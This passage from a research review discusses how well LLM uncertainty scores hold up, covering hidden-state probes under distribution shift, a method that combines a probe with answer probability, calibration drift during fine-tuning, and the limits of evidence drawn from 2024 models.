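Stacey and colleagues also found that earlier papers on probes are hard to compare. No two papers they surveyed used the same combination of OOD datasets, and 54% tested only one type of shift. Tests in which probes appeared robust often resembled the second setting, where the training data is varied and the shift is mild.

They then used a measure of unfamiliarity to combine the probe with the answer probability. The combined method relies on the probe for inputs that resemble the probe's training data and increasingly on the answer probability for inputs that don't. For Llama-3.1-8B on short answers, its ratio was 0.66 on familiar data, 0.61 with the mixture and 0.57 in the other three settings. The method assumes only that the probe is less trustworthy on unfamiliar inputs, which is a more modest assumption than that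 the answers are likely to be wrong. It therefore doesn't raise the uncertainty score just because an input is unfamiliar. The method ranks a whole test set at once, so it can't score a single question as it arrives. It also fails on long answers because the answer probability does.

### Which models the evidence covers

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2024. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters and used a larger one only as a judge. Stacey and colleagues published in 2026, but their main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which are also from 2024. They left out larger models because of the computation required.

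Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) mainly study calibration in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, and their experiments on multiple-choice questions include a somewhat newer model, Qwen3-8B. They found that calibration error is lowest early in training or fine-tuning, and that further training raises it while accuracy improves only slightly. Scores such as G-NLL and semantic entropy depend on the same probabilities, so the amount of fine-tuning could affect them too, but this would affect the OOD and perturbation results only if it changed the order of the scores.

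Repeating the tests on the largest current models would be harder. Many of the scores require token probabilities or hidden states, which companies that sell access to a model often don't provide. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so an experimenter has to decide whether to count the reasoning in G-NLL or answer length. A long chain of reasoning may mean the question is difficult, or just that the model is checking its work.

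Another reason results from 2024 models may carry over poorly is that both assumptions depend on the model's abilities. Unanswerable questions raise a model's risk less when it is better at declining them, and shuffling a passage raises the risk less when the model is better at making sense of scrambled text. Evaluations of each new model would therefore have to report its error rates on the unanswerable questions and the shuffled passages alongside the scores.
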